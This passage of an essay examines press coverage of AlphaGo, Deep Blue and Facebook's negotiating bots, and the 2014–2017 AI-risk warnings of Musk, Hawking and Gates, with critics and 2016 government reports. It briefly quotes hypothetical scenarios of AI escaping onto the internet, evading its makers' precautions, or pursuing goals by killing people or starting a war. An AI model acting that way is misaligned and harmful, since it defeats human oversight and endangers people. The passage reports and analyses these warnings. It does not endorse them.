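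The match fits the description well. DeepMind offered a prize of $1 million, put the players in the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, and streamed the games with live commentary from Go professionals. The five games were played over seven days, so newspapers had a new result to report on most days. In Britain, New Scientist ran a preview with Garry Kasparov the week before and the Daily Mail's website ran a countdown, according to the British Go Association's list. The match also reached the front page of The New York Times, according to the comparison of Chinese and American coverage described earlier (Curran, Sun and Hong, 2020).

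IBM had done much the same with Deep Blue in 1997. A University of Alberta account of the match (1997) describes a 400-seat auditorium with closed-circuit television, where chess masters kept novices entertained, and a press centre that IBM had to move as media interest grew.

In 2000, the scholar Sheryl Hamilton wrote that events like Deep Blue's matches produce "spectacular intelligence", a status "awarded for successful performance rather than essential identity" (quoted in Minocher). On this view, a machine gains its reputation for intelligence partly because an audience has watched it win and agreed on what winning means. Hamilton argued that the step from "it beat Kasparov" to "it is intelligent" takes place in public, with help from people who have an interest in the answer, though she didn't deny that Deep Blue played good chess.

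She also noticed a risk for the organisers, that spectators might decide a company had spent a fortune on a board game. IBM therefore presented chess as a route to other things, including developing drugs and managing nuclear arsenals. DeepMind made similar promises. When it retired AlphaGo from competition in May 2017, it said in a statement quoted in MetaFilter's *AlphaGo's farewell?* (2017) that the team would turn to general algorithms that might help find cures for diseases, save energy or invent new materials. One forum member replied that Google had probably not lost interest in advertising revenue. But even if the promise served as publicity, it could also have been sincere. DeepMind's later program AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

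The documentary *AlphaGo* (2017) contains one of the clearer cases of a developer, rather than a reporter, offering a game as evidence about general AI. Sormani (2022), in *Remaking Intelligence?*, analyses the scene shot by shot. DeepMind's Hassabis shows an Oxford audience the Atari program playing Breakout and tells them that after 300 games it plays about as well as any human. The program then finds the best strategy, digging a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and the audience laughs at a joke about his developers' own skill at the game. He mentions the "potential for general AI" only after this. Sormani argues that the film's editing moves viewers from the game to general AI without a pause for questions. The scene does not mention that the same method scored far below a human at Seaquest.

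### What the headlines emphasised

*AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Match Draws Global News Coverage* (2016), in the American Go E-Journal, listed ten headlines after the first game, including ones from Wired, The Washington Post and MailOnline. All ten announce the result, and none mentions a danger to anyone other than Lee. The British list is much longer and covers January to October. The selection below draws on both lists to show the range of interpretations, not how common each one was.

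| Reading | Headline | Outlet and date in 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contest | "Master of Go Board Game Is Walloped by Google Computer Program" | The New York Times, 9 March |
| Contest | "Man restores pride in losing battle with machine" | The Times, 14 March |
| Milestone | "Google achieves AI 'breakthrough' by beating Go champion" | BBC News, 27 January |
| Milestone | "Passing Go - AI milestone as Google beats champ" | Financial Times, 10 March |
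| Mystery | "Can Google's AlphaGo really feel it in its algorithms?" | Guardian online, 31 January |
| Mystery | "Computer beats champion at game based on 'intuition'" | Daily Telegraph, 10 March |
| Threat | "All systems Go for the robot takeover" | Sunday Times, 13 March |
| Threat | "How much should we fear the rise of artificial intelligence?" | The Guardian, 18 March |
| Commercial promise | "All systems Go as London leads the world in artificial intelligence" | Evening Standard online, 29 February |
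| Commercial promise | "Eric Schmidt's Alphabet starts with AI and will touch millions" | Daily Telegraph, 14 March |

News reporters covered each game as a contest or a milestone. Threatening headlines and discussion of fear mostly came later, at the weekend or after the match, when editors wanted articles about what it meant. By then they were also running reassuring articles. On 16 March, The Independent wrote on its website that AlphaGo was "a long way from being human".

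Sorting headlines this way is less objective than a table makes it look. The Financial Times headed its editorial of 10 March "Today a board game; tomorrow the world", which could be a threat, a sales forecast or a joke. The pun "All systems Go" was popular with British editors, who used it for stories about both London's technology industry and the robot takeover. Headlines can also be more alarming than the articles under them. *Go Spotting* (2017), in the American Go E-Journal, relays what a reader told the American Go Association about an engineering magazine's article called "Robopocalypse Now?". He described the title as "a bit of fluff" and said the article concluded that AI was more likely to respond oddly to unexpected input than to mislead people on purpose.

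None of the headlines in the table mentions a rapid takeoff. The closest in the British list is another from the Financial Times, "DeepMind's Go victory could herald step change in AI", but a step change in the field is far less than a machine rapidly redesigning itself. In a column later that month, *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, Nielsen (2016) gave reasons for seeing the win as a milestone. He wrote that Deep Blue's technology had proved useful for little besides chess, whereas AlphaGo captured elements of human intuition, which he expected to matter well beyond Go.

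### Move 37

Most of the mystery came from one move in the second game, the 37th overall and AlphaGo's 19th. AlphaGo placed a stone where no professional would have thought to put one. Michael Redmond, the professional commentating in English, did a double take. Kill Screen's *Just what are we losing to Google's AlphaGo* quoted him as saying, "I don't really know if it's a good or bad move."

Lee had already gone out for a cigarette when AlphaGo played the move. A review of the documentary in the American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* describes him smoking on an empty terrace at the time. When he came back, he studied the board for a long time before replying. Kill Screen, however, wrote that he left the room right after the move, and a match report quoted in *Our creative, beautiful, unpredictable machines*, a blog post from the week of the match, had him "promptly" leaving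 the table. Minocher notes that academic studies made the same mistake, and credits Philippe Sormani with correcting it.

The story spread partly because AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, a figure that scientific papers such as *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* still repeat. The figure comes from the part of the program that had learned to predict human moves, so it measures how unusual the move was, not how good. AlphaGo chose the move because its search found that the positions that followed looked promising. Wired reported the same odds for Lee's most famous move, the 78th of game four, which won him his only victory. An August article in the London Review of Books (2016) described Lee's move, nicknamed the "Touch of God", as probably the most talked-about in the history of Go, though AlphaGo's move later overtook it.

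Sormani (2023), in *Interfacing AlphaGo*, used video of the broadcast to examine how the move came to look superhuman. Aja Huang of DeepMind sat opposite Lee's chair, read AlphaGo's choice from a screen and put the stone on the board. An expert commentator responded with an "ooh", and the commentators then tried to work out what the stone was for. For most viewers, who couldn't judge the move, that reaction was the only sign that anything remarkable had happened. Sormani argues that the press relied on all this human work when it reported a "superhuman intelligence", but left it out of its reports. Mair, Brooker and colleagues (2021), in *Just what are we doing when we're describing AI?*, likewise consider the move together with the layers of commentary around it.

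This explains how the move became famous, but not whether it deserved to be. A single move can't show that a player is superhuman in the sense used here. Beating Lee in four games out of five and then beating Ke Jie comes much closer, and those results don't depend on how Redmond reacted to the move.

In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) criticise the way of talking that gives the paper its title, which presents deep learning as magical and beyond explanation, yet accurate enough to rely on. Their examples include Wired's description of move 37 as "beautiful" and of machines "capable of moments of genius", and Hassabis's comparison of the later AlphaZero's games to chess "from another dimension". They argue that AlphaGo was doing mathematical optimization on a very large scale, and that talk of genius hides this. They are more concerned about the same talk surrounding systems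 that predict crime or creditworthiness than about Go, because nobody has to answer for the mistakes of a system that everybody believes and nobody can explain.

The concern about responsibility is a good one, close to the worry about oracles in *Nature*. The argument about AlphaGo is weaker. The fact that a program works by optimization doesn't show that its moves are ordinary, just as a description of neurons firing wouldn't show that Lee's 78th move was ordinary. AlphaGo's move surprised professionals because it was strong and they had missed it. A reader can find the Wired article overwrought and still think the move was very good. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, challenges what he sees as a consensus among critical scholars that such systems are not intelligent at all, and uses writing on AlphaGo as an example.

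### Whether the story had changed since Deep Blue

Scholars disagree about whether organisers and reporters presented AlphaGo's match differently from Deep Blue's. In *Deep new*, Bory (2019) compared accounts of the 1997 Deep Blue match and the 2016 AlphaGo match in newspapers, magazines, broadcasts, books and documentaries. He argues that IBM and the broadcasters presented the first as a struggle between humankind and an obscure, humanlike opponent made of hardware, while DeepMind and the media presented the second as a fruitful collaboration with transparent, un-humanlike software.

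Bloomfield and Vurdubakis (2008), in *IBM's Chess Players*, collected headlines such as The New York Times's "IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ" and found that British newspapers repeatedly compared IBM's computers to monsters. They trace this to a fear, which they call "displacement anxiety", that an intelligent machine will take its maker's place. The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote after the second game that Deep Blue had played "Brilliantly. Creatively. Humanly.", and saw in it a sign of terrors to come. According to the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*, Kasparov took a strange move in the same match for a spark of human intelligence, but one of the engineers revealed long afterwards that it was a glitch in which the program, unable to settle on a best move, had played one at random.

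Minocher objects to the second half. Much of the 2016 coverage was still about man against machine, as the headlines above show. AlphaGo ran on a great deal of hardware and Go players could not examine it, so "transparent" is an odd word for it. Nor was it consistently described as "un-humanlike". Before the match, Hassabis told reporters that AlphaGo "plays more like a human" (quoted by Medill). After move 37, the selling point became that no human would have played that move. InfoStory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018) compares Krauthammer's column with Wired's on AlphaGo and finds the same story of a machine becoming human in both, nineteen years apart.

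Much of the conflict disappears if the two sides are describing different material. DeepMind did promote a message of collaboration, which is strongest in the documentary and in long magazine features, which reporters had time to write. Daily newspapers had to report a winner and a loser by the evening. Viewers also interpreted the film differently. Patheos' *Going to School on AlphaGo* takes inspiration from it and quotes the Wired reporter Cade Metz's view that Lee's "humanness was expanded" by the match. The philosopher Carissa Véliz saw the film as a possible warning. In *A Sad Victory* (2019), she wrote that AlphaGo and programs like it "still have to prove themselves" by making people's lives better.

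### Ke Jie and AlphaGo Zero

There was less suspense in May 2017, when Google and Chinese partners staged a match between AlphaGo and Ke Jie in Wuzhen, near Shanghai. AlphaGo won all three games. By then, accounts of how unlikely such a win had once seemed had begun to grow more dramatic. AlphaGo's developers had written that people thought the feat was a decade off, but McFadden (2017) wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence of Google's AlphaGo* that most researchers had for decades not considered it possible for a computer to beat a champion.

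Few people in China could watch live. The Guardian reported that state television had dropped plans to show the match. China Digital Times, a California-based site that collects leaked censorship orders, published an instruction forbidding websites to carry the first game live in any form, including text commentary. The government did not confirm the order, and the American Go E-Journal referred to "alleged Chinese censorship". The motive may have been Google's involvement, since China blocks most of its services, or officials may not have wanted the nation to watch its champion lose to an American company's machine.

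Chinese outlets did report the results, but the restrictions make it hard to tell from their coverage why the Chinese press had been calmer about AlphaGo than the American press. If officials were telling editors how to handle the match, a calm tone could reflect those instructions rather than familiarity with Go.

AlphaGo Zero, announced that October, played no public match against a person, and it made news because it had practised without people. The Verge's headline, as reposted on Slashdot, was *DeepMind's Go-Playing AI Doesn't Need Human Help To Beat Us Anymore*. The article called the program "entirely self-taught", which is a fair description of its practice games. But people had written the rules, the search and the learning procedure, and had chosen a task in which a program can generate unlimited perfect practice material. The article did say that the programmers had supplied the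 rules, and it repeated DeepMind's hope of designing drugs and modelling the climate. MetaFilter members discussed the news under the title *I, for one, welcome our new robot Go masters* (2017), an old joke about surrendering early to one's conquerors.

### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

In all these cases, reporters mostly got the events right, and the argument was over what to call them. But in the summer of 2017, reporters ran a story whose central event had not happened.

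In June, Mike Lewis and four colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory and Georgia Tech published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about chatbots they had built to haggle. Two players saw the same small collection of books, hats and balls, and each had a private list of what the items were worth to them. They had to agree on a division by exchanging messages in English, and both scored nothing if they failed. The researchers first trained a bot to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Then they let it practise against another bot, with its score as the reward.

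The bots were rewarded only for their score, so nothing favoured good grammar, and when both went on learning they drifted away from English. One produced lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they kept one of the pair fixed at the imitation stage and mixed in more training on the human conversations. They described all this in the June paper. Facebook mentioned in passing, in its blog post about the work, that the bots had "developed their own language for negotiating".

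In mid-July the magazine Fast Company picked up the phrase and asked in a headline whether someone should stop AI from inventing languages that humans can't understand. By the end of the month, news outlets were presenting the fix as an emergency. The Telegraph wrote "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and some websites said engineers had shut them down in a panic. Elon Musk and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had argued in public about the dangers of AI days before, which gave editors a reason to run the story.

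The researchers had changed a training setting because the output was useless to them, weeks before anyone reported it. They had not shut anything down out of fear, and no robots were involved. The "language" was repetitive English that may have carried some information about the deal.

Corrections came quickly. On 31 July one of the researchers, Dhruv Batra, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that if changing an experiment counted as shutting down AI, every researcher did it whenever they stopped a program. Gizmodo published a debunking the same day, and the BBC followed on 1 August. Zachary Lipton had this story in mind when he complained to The Guardian a year later. The false version was still circulating in July 2021, four years after the experiment, when USA Today published a fact-check explaining that Facebook had not shut down the bots.

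## Warnings from Musk, Hawking, Gates and others

Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had given most of their best-known warnings about AI by the time AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016. The table lists ten warnings from 2014 to 2017. All ten include the first of the four claims set out earlier, that advanced AI may one day be dangerous, but they differ on whether human-level AI was near and whether a rapid takeoff would follow.

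| Date | Speaker and occasion | Human-level AI near? | Rapid takeoff? | Game-playing system mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April and May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, op-ed | Perhaps within decades | Possible | IBM's *Jeopardy!* computer |
| 3 August 2014 | Musk, tweets | No date | Not addressed | None |
| Early October 2014 | Musk, Vanity Fair event | No date, but progress faster than people realise | Not addressed | None |
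| 24 October 2014 | Musk, MIT symposium | No date | Not addressed | None |
| November 2014 | Musk, comment on Edge | Serious danger within five to ten years | Not addressed | None, though he named DeepMind |
| 2 December 2014 | Hawking, BBC interview | No date | Yes | None |
| 28 January 2015 | Gates, Reddit | No, decades away | Not addressed | None |
| 19 October 2016 | Hawking, speech in Cambridge | No date | Not addressed | A computer winning at Go |
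| 15 July 2017 | Musk, US governors' meeting | No date, but progress very fast | Not addressed | AlphaGo |
| 11 August 2017 | Musk, tweets | No date | Not addressed | OpenAI's Dota 2 player |

Seven of the ten warnings in the table came before January 2016, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, so neither that win nor the Seoul match can have prompted them. Only one of the seven mentioned a game-playing machine, which played a television quiz. All three later warnings mentioned games. But the table is incomplete, and Musk's warnings from 2017 are well known partly because he brought up games, so the real difference between earlier and later warnings was probably smaller.

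### The 2014 op-ed

The earliest warning in the table is *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), which Hawking wrote with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written the standard AI textbook, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They used the film *Transcendence* to argue that people should not dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The film, which opened in April 2014, stars Johnny Depp as a scientist who becomes a superintelligent computer. The Huffington Post published the article that month, and The Independent ran a slightly different version on 1 May.

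In *Stephen Hawking*, the Independent version, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. They repeated Good's argument that a machine with superhuman intelligence could keep improving its own design, and concluded that "an explosive transition is possible". They warned that such a machine might outsmart financial markets and develop weapons that people could not understand. If aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, they argued, humanity would do more than wait, yet hardly anyone was doing serious research on the risks of AI.

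The point about physics supports the claim that such machines are possible, but it doesn't show when anyone will build one or how fast it would improve. The authors claimed only that an explosive transition could happen. The comparison with aliens goes further because it includes an arrival date. As evidence of rapid progress, the authors cited self-driving cars, digital assistants such as Siri, and the victory of IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. They expected these recent landmarks to "pale against what the coming decades will bring".

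Hawking gave nearly the same list of landmarks when he opened a research centre in Cambridge in October 2016, this time citing self-driving cars and a computer winning at Go. He had published the argument almost two years before AlphaGo provided the new example, which suggests that he used the game to illustrate a fear he already had.

Although the article had four authors, the press mostly treated it as Hawking's. The Independent's headline began with his name, and TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* mentioned the others only in the text. The op-ed named four institutes doing serious work on the problem, and three of its authors had ties to at least one of them. Moss (2014), in a Cambridge University notice, listed Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as advisers to the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Tegmark had just helped to found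 the Future of Life Institute. The Independent's notes on the authors gave their university posts and prizes but neither of these connections.

### Musk's tweets and the "demon"

Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had done so partly to keep an eye on AI, which he thought might have a dangerous outcome. On 3 August he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced this tweet and a gloomier one: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Musk added that this outcome was "increasingly probable", but he didn't give a date or describe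 a takeoff.

The Independent's headline, *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'more dangerous than nukes'*, omitted Musk's word "potentially," although the article quoted him correctly. Pasick's headline kept the uncertainty but replaced AI with robots, which Musk had not mentioned.

At a Vanity Fair event in early October, Musk said he thought nobody realised how far and how quickly AI had advanced, according to the bioethics news site Genethique. He imagined a program that was told to get rid of spam and concluded that the best way was to get rid of people. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* later reported that when the interviewer asked whether humanity could escape on his rockets, Musk thought it more likely than not that the trouble would follow people from Earth.

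Musk used his most quoted phrase on 24 October at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department. MIT News' *AeroAstro turns 100* lists him as a guest. When an audience member asked about AI, he guessed that it was "our biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to support national and perhaps international oversight. He then compared AI developers to a man in a story who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon he summons. Business Insider's *A Comment About Artificial Intelligence Left Elon Musk Frozen On Stage* quotes his conclusion as "Doesn't work out." He had to ask for the next question again because he was still thinking about AI.

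Musk's vivid demon story gave no reason to expect AI to resemble the demon. Bostrom, whose book Musk had recommended, had such reasons, but readers who saw only the quotation had to take the danger on trust. A content analysis of a sample of American newspapers found the same vagueness in coverage of existential threats generally.

### The withdrawn comment on Edge

Musk did not mean to publish his most specific prediction. On 14 November 2014 the literary agent John Brockman published a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on Edge, Brockman's website, and invited responses. A comment from Musk appeared below it and soon disappeared. Benson (2014), in *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us*, explained that Musk had emailed it to Brockman privately and the site had posted it by accident. By then a visitor had posted a screenshot on Reddit. IBTimes' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously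 Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that Musk's spokespeople confirmed he had written it.

Musk wrote that progress in AI, excluding narrow AI, was "incredibly fast" and close to exponential, and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast. He wrote, "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe ..." He said the leading companies recognised the danger but believed they could control digital superintelligences and stop bad ones from escaping onto the internet.

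News sites copied the comment in slightly different forms. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* has "artificial general intelligence" where IBTimes has "artificial intelligence", a small difference because Musk had excluded narrow AI. SlashGear also kept a sentence in which Musk described himself as normally "super pro technology" and said he had never raised the issue until recent months. IBTimes left that sentence out, which makes him look more like a habitual pessimist.

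This is the only one of the ten warnings that put serious danger within a decade. Musk did not say what the danger would be, so the prediction is hard to judge. The ten years ended in November 2024 without any superintelligence escaping onto the internet, but "something seriously dangerous" could mean much less than that. He also did not predict a rapid takeoff. He described the current pace of research, which can be fast without machines redesigning themselves.

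Press headlines added robots and killing to Musk's warning, though he had mentioned neither. Business Insider announced that killer robots would arrive within five years, and another story was headlined *Elon Musk claims robots could kill us all in FIVE YEARS* (2014). To explain what DeepMind was, the second story described a neural network that learned to play video games, since little else about the company was public. A reader could easily have concluded that the Atari player had frightened Musk.

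That may even have been partly true, though the only evidence that Musk was reacting to a game is the timing. DeepMind had shown its Atari results by the end of 2013, and Musk began to warn about AI in 2014. However, Bostrom's book also came out that summer, and in public Musk mentioned the book but never the Atari player.

### Hawking on the BBC and Gates on Reddit

On 2 December 2014, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he said this in response to a question about a new speech system he was trying. Hawking had motor neurone disease, and the system learned how he thought and suggested the words he might want next. He expected full AI to "take off on its own, and re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", while slow biological evolution held people back.

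Of the ten warnings, this one was the most direct statement of the third claim, that takeoff would be rapid. Hawking put Good's argument in one sentence and dropped the caution of the op-ed, which had described an explosive transition only as possible. A fuller quotation from AFP (2014) shows that he introduced the remark about the human race with "I think", which the BBC's version lacks. AFP also compared the scenario to the *Terminator* films. Hawking called the primitive forms of AI that already existed very useful.

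Gates answered questions from Reddit users on 28 January 2015. Shermer's *Apocalypse A.I* quotes the best-known sentence from his answers, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", without a date and straight after two warnings from 2014, so readers might assume it is also from 2014. The rest of that answer was calmer. Gates expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought would be good if people managed it well, and to become intelligent enough to worry about a few decades later. He agreed with Musk and said he didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

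They agreed about the danger but not about when it would arrive, since Musk's comment on Edge had put it five or ten years away. News stories that listed Musk, Hawking and Gates together therefore left out a large disagreement about timing. Such lists were common well before the Seoul match. In December 2014, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* described the media as "buzzing" over Musk, Hawking and Bostrom. The following May, a Slashdot user, DaveS7, wrote in *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI* that there had been "no shortage of high profile people" commenting on the subject.

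### Musk after AlphaGo

Musk first responded publicly to the Seoul match in March 2016, when he congratulated DeepMind on Twitter and said that many experts had thought the feat was ten years away.

Five months later Fortune published an exclusive clip from Werner Herzog's documentary *Lo and Behold*, in which Musk described his greatest fear about AI. Hackett (2016), in *Watch Elon Musk Divulge His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned that Musk had also backed OpenAI, then a non-profit organisation that aimed to develop AI safely. In the clip, Musk imagined an investment fund telling an AI only to maximise its portfolio, and the AI responding by buying shares in arms companies and starting a war. The film premiered in January 2016, a few days before DeepMind announced that AlphaGo existed, so Musk was not reacting to that news.

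On 15 July 2017, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should regulate it before a disaster instead of afterwards. To show how fast the field was moving, he said people had thought a computer would never beat the best Go player, or would need another twenty years, but AlphaGo could now beat the top fifty players simultaneously. In an earlier tweet, he had given the expected wait as ten years. DeepMind had never staged a match against fifty players at once, though AlphaGo Master had won 60 online games in a row against professionals the previous winter.

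Even without those exaggerations, AlphaGo shows that many people had been wrong about Go, but the governors would have needed another reason to believe that forecasts of general AI were wrong in the same direction.

Eight days later, a viewer asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about Musk's fears during a video question-and-answer session. Zuckerberg said that he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called their talk "pretty irresponsible". He argued that AI would improve people's lives over the next five to ten years by diagnosing diseases and preventing car accidents, and that anyone who wanted to slow it down would have to answer for the people it could have saved. Musk replied on Twitter on 25 July that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that "his understanding of the subject is limited".

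Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg had worked as an AI researcher, though both employed many. Zuckerberg argued well against slowing down medical software and driverless cars, but he did not address machines more capable than people, and a technology can save many lives before it becomes dangerous. Musk offered no argument. Reporters covered the exchange heavily, and within days it helped spread the false story about Facebook's negotiating chatbots.

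On 11 August OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot beat a leading professional on stage. Musk, then co-chairman of OpenAI, tweeted that it was the first AI to defeat the world's best players in competitive video gaming and that the game was "vastly more complex" than chess or Go. That evening, without linking the two messages, he also told his followers that they should be concerned about AI safety and that AI was a far greater risk than North Korea.

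The connection was weak because the program played only a restricted version of a very complicated game, and within weeks other players had found ways to beat it. Musk was also promoting his own laboratory. He may have been sincere, since he had been warning about AI for three years, but anyone who took both messages at face value would have overestimated the program's abilities.

### How famous people became experts on AI

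In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2018), the sociologist of technology Vassilis Galanos examined how these warnings became so influential. Galanos traced public statements from 2014 to 2018 chronologically, following them from the press into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls the speakers "expanding experts", people with real authority in one field who are publicly treated as authorities in another, and argues that their knowledge of AI was questionable and that people who worked on AI were largely missing from the debate.

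Some writers treated Musk's standing as a reason to believe him, or at least to pay attention, and each new article added to that standing. In August 2014 The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* conceded that his tweet might sound overdramatic, but suggested that it deserved attention because he was a prominent inventor. In October The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* explained that when such a pioneer worries about AI, "the world listens". Benson wrote that a reader could be forgiven for thinking Musk knew something the public didn't. AI specialists often commented afterwards. After Hawking's BBC interview, for instance, Imperial College London publicised a reply from Murray Shanahan, its professor of cognitive robotics.

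Russell's part in the 2014 op-ed is harder to fit into this account. He was as qualified to write about AI as anyone, and he was not merely endorsing Hawking's idea. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) summarises what he told the charity evaluator two months before the op-ed appeared, and it doesn't mention any game. Russell thought that faster progress and enormous commercial incentives had weakened the case for putting off work on the risks. He compared the likely race to build advanced AI with the development of nuclear weapons. He also doubted that anyone knew how to write down the right goals for a machine. Nor did he think rewarding good behaviour would solve the problem, because someone still has to define what earns the reward.

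Russell also suggested why so few of his colleagues had spoken up. Some associated the subject with science fiction and with a fringe of people who lacked technical credentials. Others took any talk of danger as an attack on their field, and most were busy with more immediate problems. He had run a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and came away thinking that most researchers weren't interested in the long-term effects of their work. If he was right, we can infer little from the specialists' absence from the debate about whether they agreed with the warnings.

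Because an AI researcher helped write the op-ed, it is evidence against the idea that the warning came from outside the field. Headline writers credited Hawking, though, which supports Galanos's point about who received the attention.

Musk could not have judged DeepMind's work as a researcher would, but as an early investor, according to TweakTown, he had access to it that few journalists or academics had. In the comment on Edge, he relied on this access to claim that outsiders could not know how fast AI was moving. The claim might have been true, but readers could not check it, and an investor who sees a company's best demonstrations gets a flattering picture of its progress. DeepMind beat expectations at Go sixteen months later, but Musk's broader forecast of serious danger within ten years at most was too vague for that success to confirm.

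The speakers were also less independent of each other than a list of their names suggests. Tegmark, who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wrote the op-ed with Hawking, Gates cited Musk, and Musk later gave the institute $10 million for research. Scientific American overstated these links when it reported that Gates, Hawking and Musk were all responding to an initiative by Tegmark. Hawking was answering a question about his speech software, Gates was answering a Reddit user, and Musk had been recommending Bostrom's book. Still, warnings from people who read and support each other count for less than warnings each person reached alone. Galanos recommended more research on these networks.

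*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), a later doctoral thesis by the same author, draws on interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly conducted between 2017 and 2019. The specialists complained that hype led people to expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted to exaggerating a little when they needed funding. Some of the hype therefore came from specialists, and including more of them in the debate would not necessarily have made it more sober.

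### Critics of the warnings

Lanier (2014) published one of the earliest replies, *The Myth Of AI*, on the Edge page where Musk's comment briefly appeared. He was responding to news reports about Musk and Hawking. He accepted that programs for recognising faces or translating text were useful, and had worked on some himself. But he objected to what he called a religious story about them, in which programs become living things and then take over.

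Lanier's main example was automatic translation. Programmers had tried for decades to write a compact set of rules for it and failed. The method that worked matched phrases against an enormous stock of human translations. Because slang and news keep changing, companies had to collect new examples every day, and they did not pay the translators for them. Lanier thought that presenting the result as an independent intelligence hid the translators' work and made it easier to leave them unpaid. He also expected inflated promises to lead to disappointment and cuts to research, as they had before.

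Lanier's economic complaint and Hawking's warning can both be right. A machine trained on unpaid human work may still become dangerous, and the source of its skill does not limit how far that skill can go. Lanier's argument is stronger as an explanation of why people overestimate current programs, a habit later seen in the coverage of AlphaGo.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours new technology, ridiculed the warnings. On 19 January 2016 it gave its annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed textile machines, to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse. Its president, Robert Atkinson, singled out Musk and Hawking. He granted that neither was personally a Luddite but argued that they had demonised AI and encouraged people who opposed new technology in general. The label suited Musk badly, since he had co-founded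 an AI laboratory the month before. ITIF was already tired of warnings about AI eight days before DeepMind announced AlphaGo.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in his 2017 essay *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that he did not believe AI threatened humanity's existence in the foreseeable future. He worried that focusing on this threat would divert attention and money from present problems, such as unfair decisions by software. He wrote that a machine could beat anyone at chess, but that no current research pointed toward the full intelligence of even a lower mammal. He reported that some people cited this gap to explain why apocalyptic claims came almost exclusively from people without formal training in the field, such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom.

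Russell is again a counterexample, though "almost exclusively" allows for one. Calo's observation about training also can't establish whether the claims are true. His argument about method is stronger, because it addresses the second claim directly and gives a reason to reject games as evidence for it. But it describes the methods of 2017, so someone who expected danger from methods not yet invented could accept all of it.

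### The 2016 government reports

The warnings reached the US government. On 12 October 2016, a committee of the White House's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee described an intelligence explosion that ends with people losing control of their future or dying out. It called this a long-standing theme of science fiction and noted that unnamed "influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to it.

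The committee agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and it listed strategy games among the achievements of narrow AI. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with today's problems of safety, security and privacy, and pay for research on the longer term. This reasoning holds only if methods that keep today's systems safe will also help with much more capable ones. Bostrom and others doubted that they would, because a system cleverer than its makers might get round their precautions.

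The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* the same day. The committee thought it was too soon for industry-wide rules but wanted careful scrutiny of the ethical and legal questions to start at once. It proposed a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute in London. Its main concerns were whether people could test AI systems and understand their decisions, whether the systems were biased, and who would be liable for mistakes. It made no recommendation specifically about superintelligence.

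A draft European Parliament report on robotics from May 2016 raised the possibility of AI surpassing human intellect "within the space of a few decades" and endangering the survival of the species. The resolution that Parliament adopted in February 2017 changed "a few decades" to "the long-term" and omitted the reference to survival.

These documents support part of Galanos's account. Officials in Washington felt they had to respond to famous people's fears, and European politicians briefly wrote similar fears into a draft. But a mention in a report is only modest influence, and neither the White House nor the Commons committee based its main recommendations on the warnings. Both also heard from people who worked on AI, the White House through public workshops and the committee through written and oral evidence, so it is hard to say that specialists were absent from either inquiry.

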